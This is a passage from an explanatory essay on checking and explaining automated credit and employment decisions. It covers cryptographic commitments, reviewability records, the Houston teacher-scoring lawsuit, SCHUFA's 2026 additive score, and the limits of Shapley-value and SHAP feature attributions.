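This method reveals Ana's score, so applicants could still work out the formula by pooling their results. A zero-knowledge proof reveals less, because it shows that a statement is true without disclosing anything else. The lender could prove, for example, that the formula it committed to in January, applied to Ana's "4, 1, 2", gives a score below the threshold it committed to at the same time.

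A standard illustration makes it easier to see how something like this can be proved without showing the formula. Ana is colour-blind, and a friend tells her that two balls, which look identical to her, are different colours. Ana holds them behind her back, either swaps them or doesn't, then shows them again and asks whether she swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, the friend could only guess, and the chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is less than one in a million. After 20 correct answers, Ana is convinced that the colours differ, but she hasn't learned which ball is which. Many zero-knowledge proofs similarly use challenges that the prover cannot predict.

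Microsoft's *Accountable Algorithms*, a talk abstract on this research, describes a protocol that combines the two tools and works even when all or part of a policy is secret. *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* proposes a similar approach for government access to encrypted data, where the rules may also be secret. Officials could not back-date the records, and the public could audit them without seeing their contents.

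Commitments also help with random draws. Kroll and colleagues observe that a corrupt official could rerun a computerised draw thousands or millions of times within minutes and keep the result they liked. If Ana's lender accepts one in ten borderline applicants at random, it could commit to a secret number beforehand and combine it with a number outside its control, such as the result of a later public lottery. The lender then couldn't choose the winners or rerun the draw.

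These tools leave much unchecked. A proof that the lender applied its formula to an account age of 3 years is valid even if the account is 4 years old. The proof does not cover what the clerk typed into the record or whether an officer later overruled the result, and it does not explain why the lender refused Ana.

Kroll and colleagues acknowledge that proving a rule was applied consistently does not show that the rule is a good one. A lender could commit to a formula that deducts 100 points for living in a certain district and prove that it applied the deduction to everyone there. They suggest extending the techniques to prove some facts about the rule's content, such as that it ignores race. Kim (2017), in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, replies that technical tools alone cannot prevent discriminatory outcomes, because the causes of bias often lie in wider social processes rather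 than in the code. The lender's formula does not mention race, but if one group has had less access to credit in the past, its members will tend to have newer accounts and lower scores.

### Records of what happened around the model

Because so many faults arise outside the calculation, an inspector also needs records of the steps around it. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) sets out a framework for "reviewability", which means keeping the technical and organisational records that people would need to assess a whole decision process. The idea comes from English administrative law, under which courts reviewing an official decision generally ask whether the process was correct, not whether they would have decided differently.

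They divide that process into four stages:

| Stage | What it covers | What Ana's lender might record |
|---|---|---|
| Commissioning | Defining the problem, assessing the impact, buying in products and services | Why it wanted a score, and what its supplier promised |
| Model building | Collecting and preparing data, training, testing | Which past borrowers it used, and why it chose account age |
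| Decision-making | Deployment, use, consequences | The version, time, input, score, threshold and officer's action, and what it told Ana |
| Investigation | Audits and disclosures | Who examined the system, what they found and who received the results |

For the decision-making stage, Cobbe and colleagues insist on recording what actually happens, since daily practice often departs from the written procedure. The lender's manual might require an officer to review every score from 480 to 559, while a timestamped log might show that the officer confirmed 200 refusals in ten minutes. Anyone who read only the manual would assume that someone had thought about Ana's refusal.

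They also call it "unwitting opacity" when the people responsible do not think to record something. This may be why many lenders would have no record of the officer's part. A programmer who designs a log for finding bugs has no particular reason to include it.

Cobbe and colleagues advise against recording everything, because too much material can overwhelm reviewers, detailed records about people create privacy risks, and storage can become impractical. They say an organisation should work out who might call it to account at each stage and what they would need, and should control and log access to the records themselves. This advice is sensible but hard to follow, since an organisation may not foresee which details will matter. With a simple system like the lender's, it could keep more than it expects to need, because everything needed to replay Ana's decision would fit on one line of a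 spreadsheet, provided the lender also kept one copy of each version of its system. Some laws now require logs of this general kind.

The framework is a proposal, and Cobbe and colleagues say that putting it into practice needs more research. They also accept that records are of little use unless someone has the power to act on them.

### The Houston teachers

A court case in Texas concerned scores of this kind that people could not check. From 2011 to 2015, Houston's school district rated teachers partly with a "value-added" system, which compared the growth in their students' test results with the statewide average. A software company, SAS, calculated the scores and treated its methods as trade secrets. Education Week (2017) reported that even the district could not see how the company calculated the scores. The district still treated low scores as grounds for not renewing contracts, and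 aimed to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective.

The teachers' union and several teachers sued in 2014. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas, in its *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017), considered whether teachers could check that their scores were accurate, meaning that the company had followed its own algorithms, used the right data and run properly tested software. The court treated whether the scores measured good teaching as a separate question. Inspectability is meant to let people check accuracy in a sense very close to the court's.

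The teachers received general descriptions of the method and a list of the students linked to them, but the district conceded that they could not recalculate their own scores. The district did not verify the scores either. The union's expert had far more access to the computer code than a teacher would get and still could not reproduce the scores. This supports the claim that partial access to code is not enough, but it does not show that full access to the code and data would also have failed.

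The teachers faced a further obstacle because each score depended on the results of other teachers' students, whereas Ana's depends only on her own record. The district explained that correcting one teacher's information would mean paying to rerun the analysis for the entire district, which could change everyone else's scores. The court called this a "house-of-cards fragility" and concluded that no teacher could verify her own score without the data behind all the scores. Small errors also mattered, since a teacher with a score of −2.01 fell into the lowest category and one with −1.99 did not.

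The court relied on an earlier case in which two air traffic controllers lost their jobs over drug tests. The samples had been destroyed, so the controllers could not have them tested independently, and an appeal court ruled that this denied them due process. Similarly, nobody can repeat an automated decision without the stored input.

The district had asked the court to dismiss the claims without a trial. The court dismissed all of them except the claim about fair procedure, and it did not strike the system down. Among the claims it dismissed was the claim that the system was irrational. It also rejected the complaint that the rules were too vague, because teachers knew that a low score could cost them their jobs and had general information about how the system worked. In effect, the court accepted that the district had told teachers enough in advance, but it found that they had no adequate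 way to check their scores afterwards.

The court did not think the company had to publish its secrets. It wrote that if a public body bases such important decisions on secret algorithms that are incompatible with due process, the proper remedy is to overturn the policy and leave the secrets intact. A zero-knowledge proof might in principle have offered an alternative by showing, without disclosing the code, that the company had run the same code for every teacher. But it would not have revealed errors in the database of student results, and it is unclear whether a court would accept it as independent testing.

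The case never reached that point because the two sides settled in October 2017. According to the union's press release, reprinted in Ravitch's *Good News VAM Is Dead in Houston* (2017), the district agreed not to dismiss teachers over value-added scores as long as teachers could not independently test or challenge the scores. The American Federation of Teachers published the union's view that this ended the practice altogether, because the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the court's standard.

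## Decomposition: how much each factor counted

Suppose the lender replays Ana's decision and gets 490 again. She then knows that it calculated her score correctly, which the Houston teachers could never confirm about theirs. She still doesn't know whether her missed payment or the age of her account lowered her score more. Decomposition can tell her, provided it breaks down her decision and not just the model.

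### Taking a model apart and dividing up a decision

Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2022), in *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms*, call a model decomposable if a person can explain each of its parts. The lender's formula easily meets this definition, since 20 is the amount added for each year of account age and 60 is the amount subtracted for each missed payment.

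Someone can take a model apart without being able to divide up its decisions, like the engineer who prints out every parameter of a neural network. The reverse is also possible. If the lender accepted trial applications, Ana could start from the record of a successful applicant, swap in her own figures one at a time and note how far the score moved at each step. With a formula like the lender's, those movements divide up the decision exactly, and she need not have seen a single parameter. (With models that are not additive, the result can depend on the order of the swaps.)

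The distinction also explains how Zerilli and colleagues can reject an algorithm's internal workings as the standard for transparency and still want people to learn how it weighed the factors. Their objection draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished explaining something as a mechanism from explaining what it does in terms of beliefs and desires. If Mary stays at home on a Saturday night, people want to hear that she overspent last week and is saving for a house, not a catalogue of her brain states. Taking a model apart gives the first kind of explanation, while dividing up a decision is closer to the second, because an applicant might well ask a human loan officer whether the missed payment or the new account bothered her more.

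Zerilli and colleagues also expect a human decider's stated reasons to come down to the most decisive of three or four factors. In Ana's formula, the most decisive factor is surprisingly hard to identify, even when the whole formula is visible.

### Parameters, contributions and importance

The missed-payment parameter is 60 points per payment, and the account-age parameter is 20 points per year. Because the units differ, the first number being three times the second does not make missed payments three times as influential. If the lender recorded account age in months, the account-age parameter would drop to about 1.67 and every applicant's score would stay the same.

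A contribution is the part of one person's score assigned to one factor, measured against a baseline, or reference case. Contributions are in points, so they can be compared across factors.

A factor's importance is how much it moves scores across all the lender's decisions. One simple measure is the average size of its contribution, whether positive or negative. Suppose the lender's typical applicant has an 8-year-old account, no missed payments and 1 enquiry. On average, applicants differ from this by 5 years in account age and by 1 in enquiries. One applicant in ten has missed one payment, and the rest have missed none. Account age then moves a score by 100 points on average, enquiries by 15 and missed payments by 6. Missed payments are the least important factor overall, despite having the largest parameter, because few applicants have any.

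This average is a poor guide to Ana's case, because she did miss a payment, and it also depends on who applies. If the lender began advertising to students, most of whom have new accounts, the importance of every factor could change even if the formula stayed the same.

### One refusal against three baselines

In an additive rule, where each factor adds or subtracts its own points regardless of the others, the contribution of a factor is:

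contribution = parameter × (value in this case − value in the baseline case)

Here are Ana's contributions against three baselines. Her own record is 4 years, 1 missed payment and 2 enquiries.

| Baseline | Baseline's score | Account age | Missed payments | Enquiries | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros (0, 0, 0) | 500 | 20 × (4 − 0) = +80 | −60 × (1 − 0) = −60 | −15 × (2 − 0) = −30 | −10 |
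| Typical applicant (8, 0, 1) | 645 | 20 × (4 − 8) = −80 | −60 × (1 − 0) = −60 | −15 × (2 − 1) = −15 | −155 |
| Applicant who just passes (6, 1, 0) | 560 | 20 × (4 − 6) = −40 | −60 × (1 − 1) = 0 | −15 × (2 − 0) = −30 | −70 |

Each sum equals Ana's 490 minus the baseline's score. This holds for any baseline because the 500 appears in both scores and cancels out, leaving only each parameter multiplied by the difference in its factor.

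Compared with a baseline of all zeros, the missed payment counted most against Ana, and her account age was the only factor in her favour. Compared with either the typical applicant or the applicant who just passes, her account age counted most against her. The missed payment had no effect in the comparison with the applicant who just passes, because that applicant had missed one too. All of these figures are correct, and nobody has hidden anything from Ana.

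The all-zeros row can look like the neutral one, since it simply reads the terms off the formula. But what counts as zero depends on how the lender stores its data. Suppose it stored the year in which the account opened. In 2026, it could write its rule as:

score = 41,020 − 20 × (opening year) − 60 × (missed payments) − 15 × (recent credit enquiries)

Every applicant would get the same score as before. Ana opened her account in 2022, so her account's contribution would now be −40,440 against a baseline of all zeros, which represents someone whose account dates from the year 0. Compared with the typical applicant, who opened an account in 2018, the contribution is −80 under either version of the rule.

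### Choosing a baseline

The all-zeros baseline is good enough for checking the lender's arithmetic, since adding the three contributions to 500 gives Ana's score. It doesn't explain the refusal well, because the lender would also refuse an applicant who scored 500. The comparison only explains why Ana scored 10 points lower than that applicant.

Comparing Ana with the typical applicant shows how she stands among the people who apply. An auditor could use the same baseline to see which factor lowers a particular group's scores. Someone has to choose which group the typical applicant represents, though, and the choice affects the result. If applicants under 25 typically have a 3-year-old account, Ana's account age counts 20 points in her favour when she is compared with them and 80 points against her when she is compared with all applicants. This baseline also explains more than the refusal,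 because the typical applicant clears the threshold by 85 points. Ana scored 155 points below the typical applicant, but she did not need 85 of those points to be approved.

To explain the refusal, the best comparison is with an applicant who just passes, because the contributions then add up to the 70 points by which Ana fell short. But more than one record just passes. Someone with a 3-year-old account, no missed payments and no enquiries also scores 560. Compared with that applicant, Ana's contributions are +20 for account age, −60 for the missed payment and −30 for enquiries. They still sum to −70, but the missed payment is now the main adverse factor and her account age again counts in her favour.

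The lender could exploit this by blaming the missed payment, which points to Ana's own conduct. If it blames the age of her account instead, people may ask whether the rule is fair to the young. Lima and colleagues warn that explanations given after a decision can make people seem to have had more control over it, and so more responsibility for it, than they did, and that designers could take advantage of this. They are mostly concerned with models too opaque to understand directly, but a lender with a published formula could do the same by choosing the comparison.

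The lender could avoid the suspicion by using the average of everyone who scored exactly 560 as its baseline. If half of them had one of the two records above and half had the other, the average would be 4.5 years, half a missed payment and no enquiries. Ana's contributions would then be −10, −30 and −30. Nobody has missed half a payment, but the lender could not choose this baseline to suit itself. If it does not use the average, it should fix a baseline before it decides any cases and state it whenever it reports contributions. Even then, Ana could not learn from the figures what she would have to change to get the loan.

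### SCHUFA's score of March 2026

SCHUFA, Germany's main credit reference agency, now uses a largely additive score. It holds data on about 68 million people, nearly every adult in Germany, according to *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a complaints review by vzbv, the federation of German consumer organisations. A legal briefing published by Mondaq reports that on 17 March 2026 SCHUFA replaced a score that used about 250 data attributes with one that uses twelve criteria. SCHUFA describes the new score as "the world's first completely transparent score for creditworthiness checks". Each criterion earns points, which people can add up themselves.

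Jäger's (2026) consumer guide, *Neuerungen bei der Schufa*, lists the lowest and highest points for every criterion. The table applies them to an invented customer, Jonas, who has had a bank account with an overdraft for four years, has never borrowed, and moved house three months ago.

| Criterion | Possible points | Jonas | His points | Below the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment defaults | 100–264 | None | 264 | 0 |
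| Age of oldest bank contract | 0–69 | 4 years | 23 | 46 |
| Age of oldest credit card | 0–81 | No card | 24 | 57 |
| Time at current address | 0–94 | 3 months | 0 | 94 |
| Age of newest credit line | 0–36 | None | 36 | 0 |
| Account and card enquiries or new contracts, past 12 months | 0–117 | 2 | 44 | 73 |
| Enquiries from outside banking, past 12 months | 0–99 | 1 | 99 | 0 |
| Instalment loans taken out, past 12 months | 0–66 | None | 66 | 0 |
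| Longest remaining loan term | 0–61 | No loan | 61 | 0 |
| Credit status | 0–19 | No instalment loan | 9 | 10 |
| Property loan or guarantee | 0–55 | None | 0 | 55 |
| Identity check | 0–38 | Done | 38 | 0 |
| Total | 100–999 | | 664 | 335 |

The lowest possible points add up to 100 and the highest to 999, which matches SCHUFA's published scale. (Mondaq's briefing starts the scale at 0 and lists the customer's age among the criteria, both of which conflict with SCHUFA's own tables.) SCHUFA sorts the totals into bands, and Jonas's 664 is in the "acceptable" band, which runs from 642 to 708 according to Expatica's guide for foreign residents.

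Most criteria have no single parameter like the lender's 20 points a year. For the age of the oldest bank contract, SCHUFA awards 23 points at four years, 49 at ten and 69 at twenty, so the six years from four to ten add more points than the next ten. Each criterion's contribution can still be calculated because the score is a sum of points. Jonas subtracts the baseline's points from his own for each criterion, instead of multiplying by a parameter.

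He still has to choose a baseline. Compared with a perfect score of 999, his new address lowers his score the most, by 94 points. Suppose that six months earlier he had been at his old address for ten years, which earns 63 points, and had no account or card enquiries, with everything else the same. His score then would have been 800, in the top band. Compared with that score, the enquiries lowered his score by 73 points and the move by 63, so the enquiries are the main adverse factor.

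As in the lender's formula, zero points is not neutral here. SCHUFA gives 24 points to someone without a credit card and none to someone whose first card is less than six months old. The new cardholder gets 14 points after six months and 23 after a year, still one point fewer than someone with no card.

One event can also affect several criteria. For example, someone with no bank contract, no recent enquiries and no identity check on file might take out a first credit card. The points for credit card age fall from 24 to 0. The points for the oldest bank contract also fall, from 18 to 0, because SCHUFA counts credit cards as bank contracts. If the application and the new contract come within 28 days of each other, they count as one event, which takes off another 35 points by SCHUFA's figures. The identity check that comes with the contract adds 38, according to SCHUFA. In total, the score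 drops by 39 points. To find out how much the card counted, this person would have to add up four rows of the table, and the answer would be different for someone who already had an old bank account.

SCHUFA adds up the points unless the customer has an open payment default. In that case, it calculates no score and tells the enquiring company only that a default exists, so the default has no contribution in points. Once the customer settles the default, they get 100 points for this criterion, rising to 135 after one year and 152 after two.

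SCHUFA also says that the weighting of enquiries is now around 20 percent, down from 40 percent in its earlier score for banks. It does not explain how it calculated this, but it may mean their share of the available points, since the two enquiry criteria carry at most 216 of the 999 points, or about 22 percent. Either way, the figure would not help Jonas understand his fall from 800 to 664, because enquiries account for 73 of those 136 points, more than half.

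### What people could not find out from the points

Consumer advice centres collected complaints about the new score between March and May 2026. vzbv analysed a selection of especially striking cases, so we cannot tell from them how common the problems are. Some people reported a sudden drop, for example from "outstanding" to "acceptable", and said they could not tell which factors caused it. Several asked SCHUFA but received only general remarks about the method.

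Anyone can add up the new score, but many of these people were comparing it with an old one. Jonas can subtract his April points from his October points because the same twelve criteria produced both. The old score was a percentage built from about 250 attributes, so it can't be compared with the new one criterion by criterion. One man complained that his score fell sharply under the new system a day after the old one had upgraded him. His record may not have changed. To explain his drop, SCHUFA would have to run his record through both rules and show where their scoring differs, but its published points cover only the new rule.

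Other complaints were about what the score leaves out. A man with more than €300,000 in readily available money and no debts got 695, which is only "acceptable". None of the twelve criteria measures savings, so his money earned him no points. A 22-year-old complained that the score penalised him for being young. Jäger reports SCHUFA's position that age is not a criterion, and that two thirds of people aged 18 to 25 have a good or outstanding score. Both sides may be right, because if he opened his first bank account at 18, he can have at most 23 of the 69 points for his oldest bank contract. Decomposition would record the missing points under the contract and none under his age, so an auditor looking for age discrimination also has to compare the scores of young and old people.

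Someone else asked what her flat had to do with her finances. She could look up how many points her address had earned, but she was asking for a justification. SCHUFA answers that people who have recently moved in are more likely to get into payment difficulties. That explains why it uses the criterion, but whether it justifies lowering people's scores for moving is a separate question.

The points also explain only the score, and a company may base its decision on other things. Jäger notes that banks often have their own criteria and look at income and spending. She also reports that only about a quarter of SCHUFA's partner companies would use the new score at first, with half expected by the end of 2026, and that banks would not switch before 2028. Until then, when a bank refuses a customer, the twelve figures may add up to a score that the bank did not use.

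## Decomposition when factors interact

In the lender's formula and in SCHUFA's score, a factor adds the same number of points whatever else is in the record. In models trained on past borrowers, the effect of one factor often depends on the value of another, which statisticians call an interaction. For example, a missed payment may hardly matter for someone with a steady salary but matter a great deal for someone whose income varies.

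Suppose a second lender uses a model that estimates each applicant's risk of default, and refuses anyone above 25%. Ben is self-employed and has missed a payment. For applicants who resemble him in every other respect, the model gives these risks:

| | No missed payment | Missed payment |
|---|---|---|
| Employed | 10% | 20% |
| Self-employed | 10% | 50% |

Ben's risk is 40 points higher than that of the baseline applicant, who is employed and has no missed payment. He asks how many of the 40 points came from the missed payment.

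One way to answer is to add each factor to the baseline on its own. The missed payment adds 10 points and self-employment adds none, which leaves 30 points unexplained. Another way is to remove each factor separately from Ben's record. His risk would fall by 40 points without the missed payment and by 30 without self-employment. That makes 70 points, which is 30 too many. Both calculations describe the model correctly. The 30 points appear only when both factors are present, so the first calculation leaves them out and the second counts them twice.

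The lender could avoid the problem by reporting three figures: 10 points for the missed payment, 0 for self-employment and 30 for the combination. These add up to 40 and show how much comes from the combination. But the number of possible combinations roughly doubles with every extra factor. Twelve interacting factors could need 4,095 figures, and twenty could need more than a million. Anyone who wants a single figure per factor needs a rule for dividing each combination's points among its factors.

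### The Shapley value

The best-known rule comes from game theory. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1951 to divide the gains from a joint effort among the players. Here the factors are the players and the rise in risk is the gain. The method adds the factors one at a time, in every possible order. For each factor, it then averages the change in risk when that factor is added.

| Order | Missed payment adds | Self-employment adds |
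|---|---|---|
| Missed payment first | 10 | 30 |
| Self-employment first | 40 | 0 |
| Average | 25 | 15 |

So the missed payment gets (10 + 40)/2 = 25 points and self-employment gets (30 + 0)/2 = 15. For any number of factors n, the share of factor i is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

S is a group of factors that does not include i, |S| is the number of factors in it, and v(S) is the model's output when only those factors are present. The sum runs over every such group, including the empty one. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. With two factors, this fraction is always 1/2, so the formula gives the averages in the table. If a rule is additive, a factor adds the same amount in every order, so the formula gives the contributions already worked out for Ana.

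The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies four axioms:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to the whole difference from the baseline.
- Symmetry: two factors that have the same effect in every combination get the same share.
- Dummy: a factor that never changes the output gets nothing.
- Linearity: if the output is the sum of two parts, a factor's share is the sum of its shares in the parts.

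Ben's 40 points consist of 10 that appear whenever there is a missed payment and 30 that appear only when both factors are present. Self-employment has no effect on the first part, which makes it a dummy, so the missed payment gets all 10 points. In the second part, neither factor has any effect without the other, so they are symmetrical and get 15 each. Linearity allows the two parts to be added, giving 25 points to the missed payment and 15 to self-employment.

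The even split of the 30 points therefore follows from the axioms, and inspecting the model could not confirm or refute it. If the lender instead divided the interaction in proportion to each factor's effect alone, the missed payment would get all 40 points, but this rule breaks linearity. Ben might prefer to add the factors in the order they occurred. If he had been self-employed for ten years and missed the payment last month, his risk would have been 10% until last month and then risen to 50%, so the missed payment would again get all 40 points. This rule breaks symmetry because it treats the later factor differently from the earlier one.

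Symmetry is easier to defend when the players are people, who deserve equal pay for equal contributions, than when they are factors such as a missed payment and a type of employment. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, accept the axioms as natural requirements but describe attributions as "a kind of forced linearization of the function". In Ben's case, that means describing the model as if it added 25 and 15, even though its factors interact.

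### Filling in the absent factors

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built a widely used method, SHAP, on the Shapley value. They showed that six existing methods all explain a prediction as a starting value plus one number per factor. They argued that these numbers should have three properties, and that only the Shapley value has all three. The starting value and the numbers should add up to the model's output. An absent factor should get zero. A factor's number should not fall if the model changes so that the factor's effect stays the same or grows in every combination of the other factors.

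Lundberg and Lee derived their result from an older theorem with a third axiom, symmetry, which they considered redundant in this setting. The thesis *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) corrects their proof and includes a restricted form of symmetry among the conditions for uniqueness. Symmetry matters in practice because it gives Ben's two factors 15 points each.

The formula also requires the model's output when some factors are absent, and most models cannot run on a record with blanks. In the table above, an absent factor took its value from the baseline applicant. SHAP usually averages over many applicants instead, in one of two common ways.

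Suppose the second lender has 100 applicants who are alike in other respects. Sixty are employed with no missed payment, 20 are employed with one, 10 are self-employed with none, and 10 are self-employed with one. Their average risk is 16%. To find the output when only Ben's missed payment is known, the lender could draw his employment status from all 100 applicants, of whom 20% are self-employed. That gives 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 50% = 26%. It could instead draw only from the 30 applicants who have missed a payment, a third of whom are self-employed, which gives 30%. When only his self-employment is known, the two methods give 22% and 30%.

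| How the lender fills in an absent factor | Starting risk | Missed payment | Self-employment | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the baseline applicant | 10% | 25 | 15 | 40 |
| From all applicants | 16% | 19 | 15 | 34 |
| From applicants who share Ben's known factors | 16% | 17 | 17 | 34 |

All three rows are Shapley values for the same model and the same man. Sundararajan and Najmi conclude that this variety makes the claim of uniqueness meaningless, since the axioms determine each factor's share only after someone has chosen how to represent a factor's absence.

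The last method can give a share to a factor that the model does not use. Suppose the lender removes employment status from its model, which now gives everyone with a missed payment a risk of 40% and everyone else 10%. Half of the self-employed applicants have missed a payment, against 30% of all applicants. Learning that Ben is self-employed therefore raises his expected risk from 19% to 25%, and self-employment gets a share of 3 points. Sundararajan and Najmi saw the same effect in a model that used only three of ten variables to predict the progress of diabetes. The method gave the other seven non-zero shares too. They warn that someone checking a model for fairness could wrongly conclude that it uses a forbidden factor.

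Drawing from all applicants avoids that mistake but can create implausible cases, such as a 20-year-old with a 25-year-old bank account. The model's output for such a person may be arbitrary, because nobody like that was in its training data. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues that the choice between the two methods should depend on how the explanation will be used. Drawing from all applicants seems the better default for explaining a past decision, because Ben is asking what the model did with his data. An investigator who suspects that missed payments stand in for self-employment might reasonably prefer the other method.

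The lender also has to decide which output to divide among the factors. Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, found that the most important factor, and even the sign of a factor's share, can depend on whether the explanation concerns a probability, its log-odds or the final decision. (Log-odds are the logarithm of the odds, and many models add up factors' contributions on this scale.) Ben's missed payment accounts for 63% of the rise in probability over the baseline applicant's and 68% of the rise in log-odds. It accounts for 50% of the decision, since the lender would have accepted him with either factor alone.

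### Why a share does not predict what a change would do

The table of risks shows that a record without the missed payment would bring Ben's risk down from 50% to 10%. He might expect it to fall only to 25%, because the missed payment accounts for 25 points in his explanation. Taking a salaried job would bring his risk down to 20%, and the lender would accept him. If he expected the job to save him only 15 points, he might conclude that his risk would still be 35%, too high for a loan.

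A worse problem is that a factor's share can be zero even when changing that factor would change the risk. A model might give a risk of 10% with neither factor, 30% with a missed payment alone, 20% with self-employment alone and 20% with both. Self-employment adds 10 points when it comes first and subtracts 10 when it comes second, so its Shapley value, the average of the two, is zero. Yet if Ben, who has both factors, took a salaried job, his risk would rise from 20% to 30%.

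Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that this problem is very general. They considered methods, such as SHAP and Integrated Gradients, whose shares add up to the difference from a baseline and which treat the factors of an additive model separately. Integrated Gradients follows a path from the baseline to the case and adds up the slopes of the model's output along the way. The theorem concerns someone who sees only the shares and wants to know how the model behaves near a particular case, for example whether raising a factor would raise or lower the output.

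Such a person needs a test with high sensitivity, which detects an effect when there is one, and high specificity, which reports none when there is none. Bilodeau and colleagues measure both by the worst case among the possible models and show that:

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

If the test is guaranteed to detect a real effect 80% of the time, then for some model without the effect, it will report one at least 80% of the time. Answering "yes" at random 80% of the time, without looking at the shares, would work just as well.

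The proof relies on shares comparing a case with others far from it. If two models respond identically to account ages between 3 and 5 years, changing how one of them treats accounts older than 10 years can give Ana's account age of 4 years almost any share in that model, even though a small change in her account age would still have the same effect. Two models can also respond in opposite directions to small changes in her account age and still give it the same share.

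The theorem has three conditions. The factor must vary continuously, although Bilodeau and colleagues say the proof extends to factors with more than a few distinct values. The baseline must include cases outside the neighbourhood of interest. The range of possible models must be fairly rich, as it is with neural networks. If Ana knows that her lender's rule is linear, the theorem does not apply, and she can work out exactly how the rule behaves from the shares and the baseline.

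Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments, because a worst-case proof doesn't show how well the methods work on the models that people train. They trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, including one on credit approval, and tried to infer from the shares whether increasing a factor would increase the output and whether the output was sensitive to the factor. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler methods that measure the slope near the case sometimes did much better on tables of data, but every method was close to chance on images.

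SHAP's arithmetic is sound, since Ben's 25 and 15 still divide up the 40 points as the axioms require. But the result shows that people should not use these shares to answer questions about changes, which is what many applicants want to know about. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model on altered cases instead. In one of their examples, checking whether a model is sensitive to any of ten factors takes roughly 20,000 runs, but Ben needs only one run for each change he is considering.

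### Methods that disagree about the same case

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly explain models to customers and managers. Twenty-two almost always used more than one explanation method on the same prediction, and 21 said they had often seen the methods disagree. One described a loan refusal in which a bankruptcy favoured refusal according to one explanation and approval according to another.

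Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods on four datasets. Because the methods report numbers on different scales, they compared which factors ranked highest, in what order and with what sign. The methods disagreed more on German Credit, a dataset with 20 facts about each of 1,000 loan applicants, than on a criminal justice dataset with seven factors. They disagreed at least as much about a neural network as about a simpler statistical model. With news articles, where each word is a factor, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than one in ten of the top words. With images, agreement depended on whether the factors were patches or single pixels. SHAP and LIME, a method that fits a simple linear model around one case, agreed closely on patches, with a rank correlation of about 0.90. On single pixels, two other methods had a correlation of 0.001.

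Some of these disagreements would occur even with Ana's formula, which is fully published. A method that measures slopes would report the formula's parameters and rank the missed payment first. A method that multiplies each slope by Ana's figure for that factor would report her contributions against a baseline of all zeros and rank her account age first. These two explanations disagree by the data scientists' criteria, though neither is wrong.

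The same thing probably explains a pattern in Krishna and colleagues' results. Two slope-based methods agreed with each other, and Integrated Gradients agreed with the method that multiplies slopes by the applicant's figures, but the two pairs disagreed strongly. The second pair perform the same calculation when the rule is linear and the baseline is all zeros.

So disagreement between methods does not prove that any of them is wrong about the model. But it creates a practical problem, because users often do not know which question each method answers. Krishna and colleagues showed participants pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, people used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or said they did not know how to choose. A lender in their position might send Ben whichever explanation its software produced by default. A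 less honest lender could run all six methods and send the explanation least likely to cause a complaint.

### How defenders reply

The most common defence of these methods is that they work if people state their assumptions. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that it usually makes no sense to ask which of two conflicting explanations is correct, because the answer depends on which axioms one prefers. They propose a ten-item checklist for anyone who publishes attributions. In Ben's case, the lender would at least have to state the baseline, how it filled in absent factors and which output it divided among the factors. Ben might not understand much of this, but an auditor could use it to recompute his figures.

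However, Sarpong and Commey misdescribe Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem as showing that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements, so that disagreement is unavoidable. The theorem would apply even if everyone used SHAP with the same settings and no two explanations disagreed. A complete checklist would make Ben's 15 points for self-employment reproducible, but he would still be wrong to conclude from them that a salaried job could not get him the loan.

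A second approach looks for groups of cases in which the methods agree. *GRANITE* (2026) attributes disagreement to two choices, how a method fills in absent factors and how it treats interactions, and searches for regions of the data where these choices make little difference. In Ben's example, the regions are easy to find. A missed payment adds 10 points for employed applicants and 40 for self-employed ones, so within each group there is no interaction left to divide between the factors. Telling Ben that a missed payment adds 40 points for self-employed applicants is simpler than giving him the Shapley value, and more useful to him. Such groups may be hard to find in a model with dozens of interacting factors.

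In *The Explanation Game*, Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025) accept that current SHAP scores can mislead the people who receive them, but argue that this is no reason to give up Shapley values. They propose a new definition of SHAP, which they say removes the known flaws, and report preliminary experiments in support. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) reviews cases in which standard scores mislead about which factors are relevant. These cases include models whose outputs vary continuously, so the problem is not limited to artificial yes-or-no examples.

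In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) ask when an explanation gives its recipient new information about a model. They start with all the models that could have produced the decision, then remove those for which the explanation would have been different. The explanation is informative only if the remaining set is less complex than the original, where complexity is measured by how well the models in a set can fit random labels. By this standard, a lender that explains Ben's 50% risk by truthfully repeating the figure has given him an uninformative explanation.

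SHAP explanations fail the test if Ben knows only that the lender uses a decision tree, a model that sorts cases through a series of yes-or-no questions. They pass if he also knows that no case goes through more than a few questions. Günther and colleagues therefore suggest that developers disclose how simple or stable a model is, or provide explanations that hold for a whole region around the case. Their result supports using SHAP with fairly simple models, but gives little support for using it with the most complex ones, where people need explanations most.

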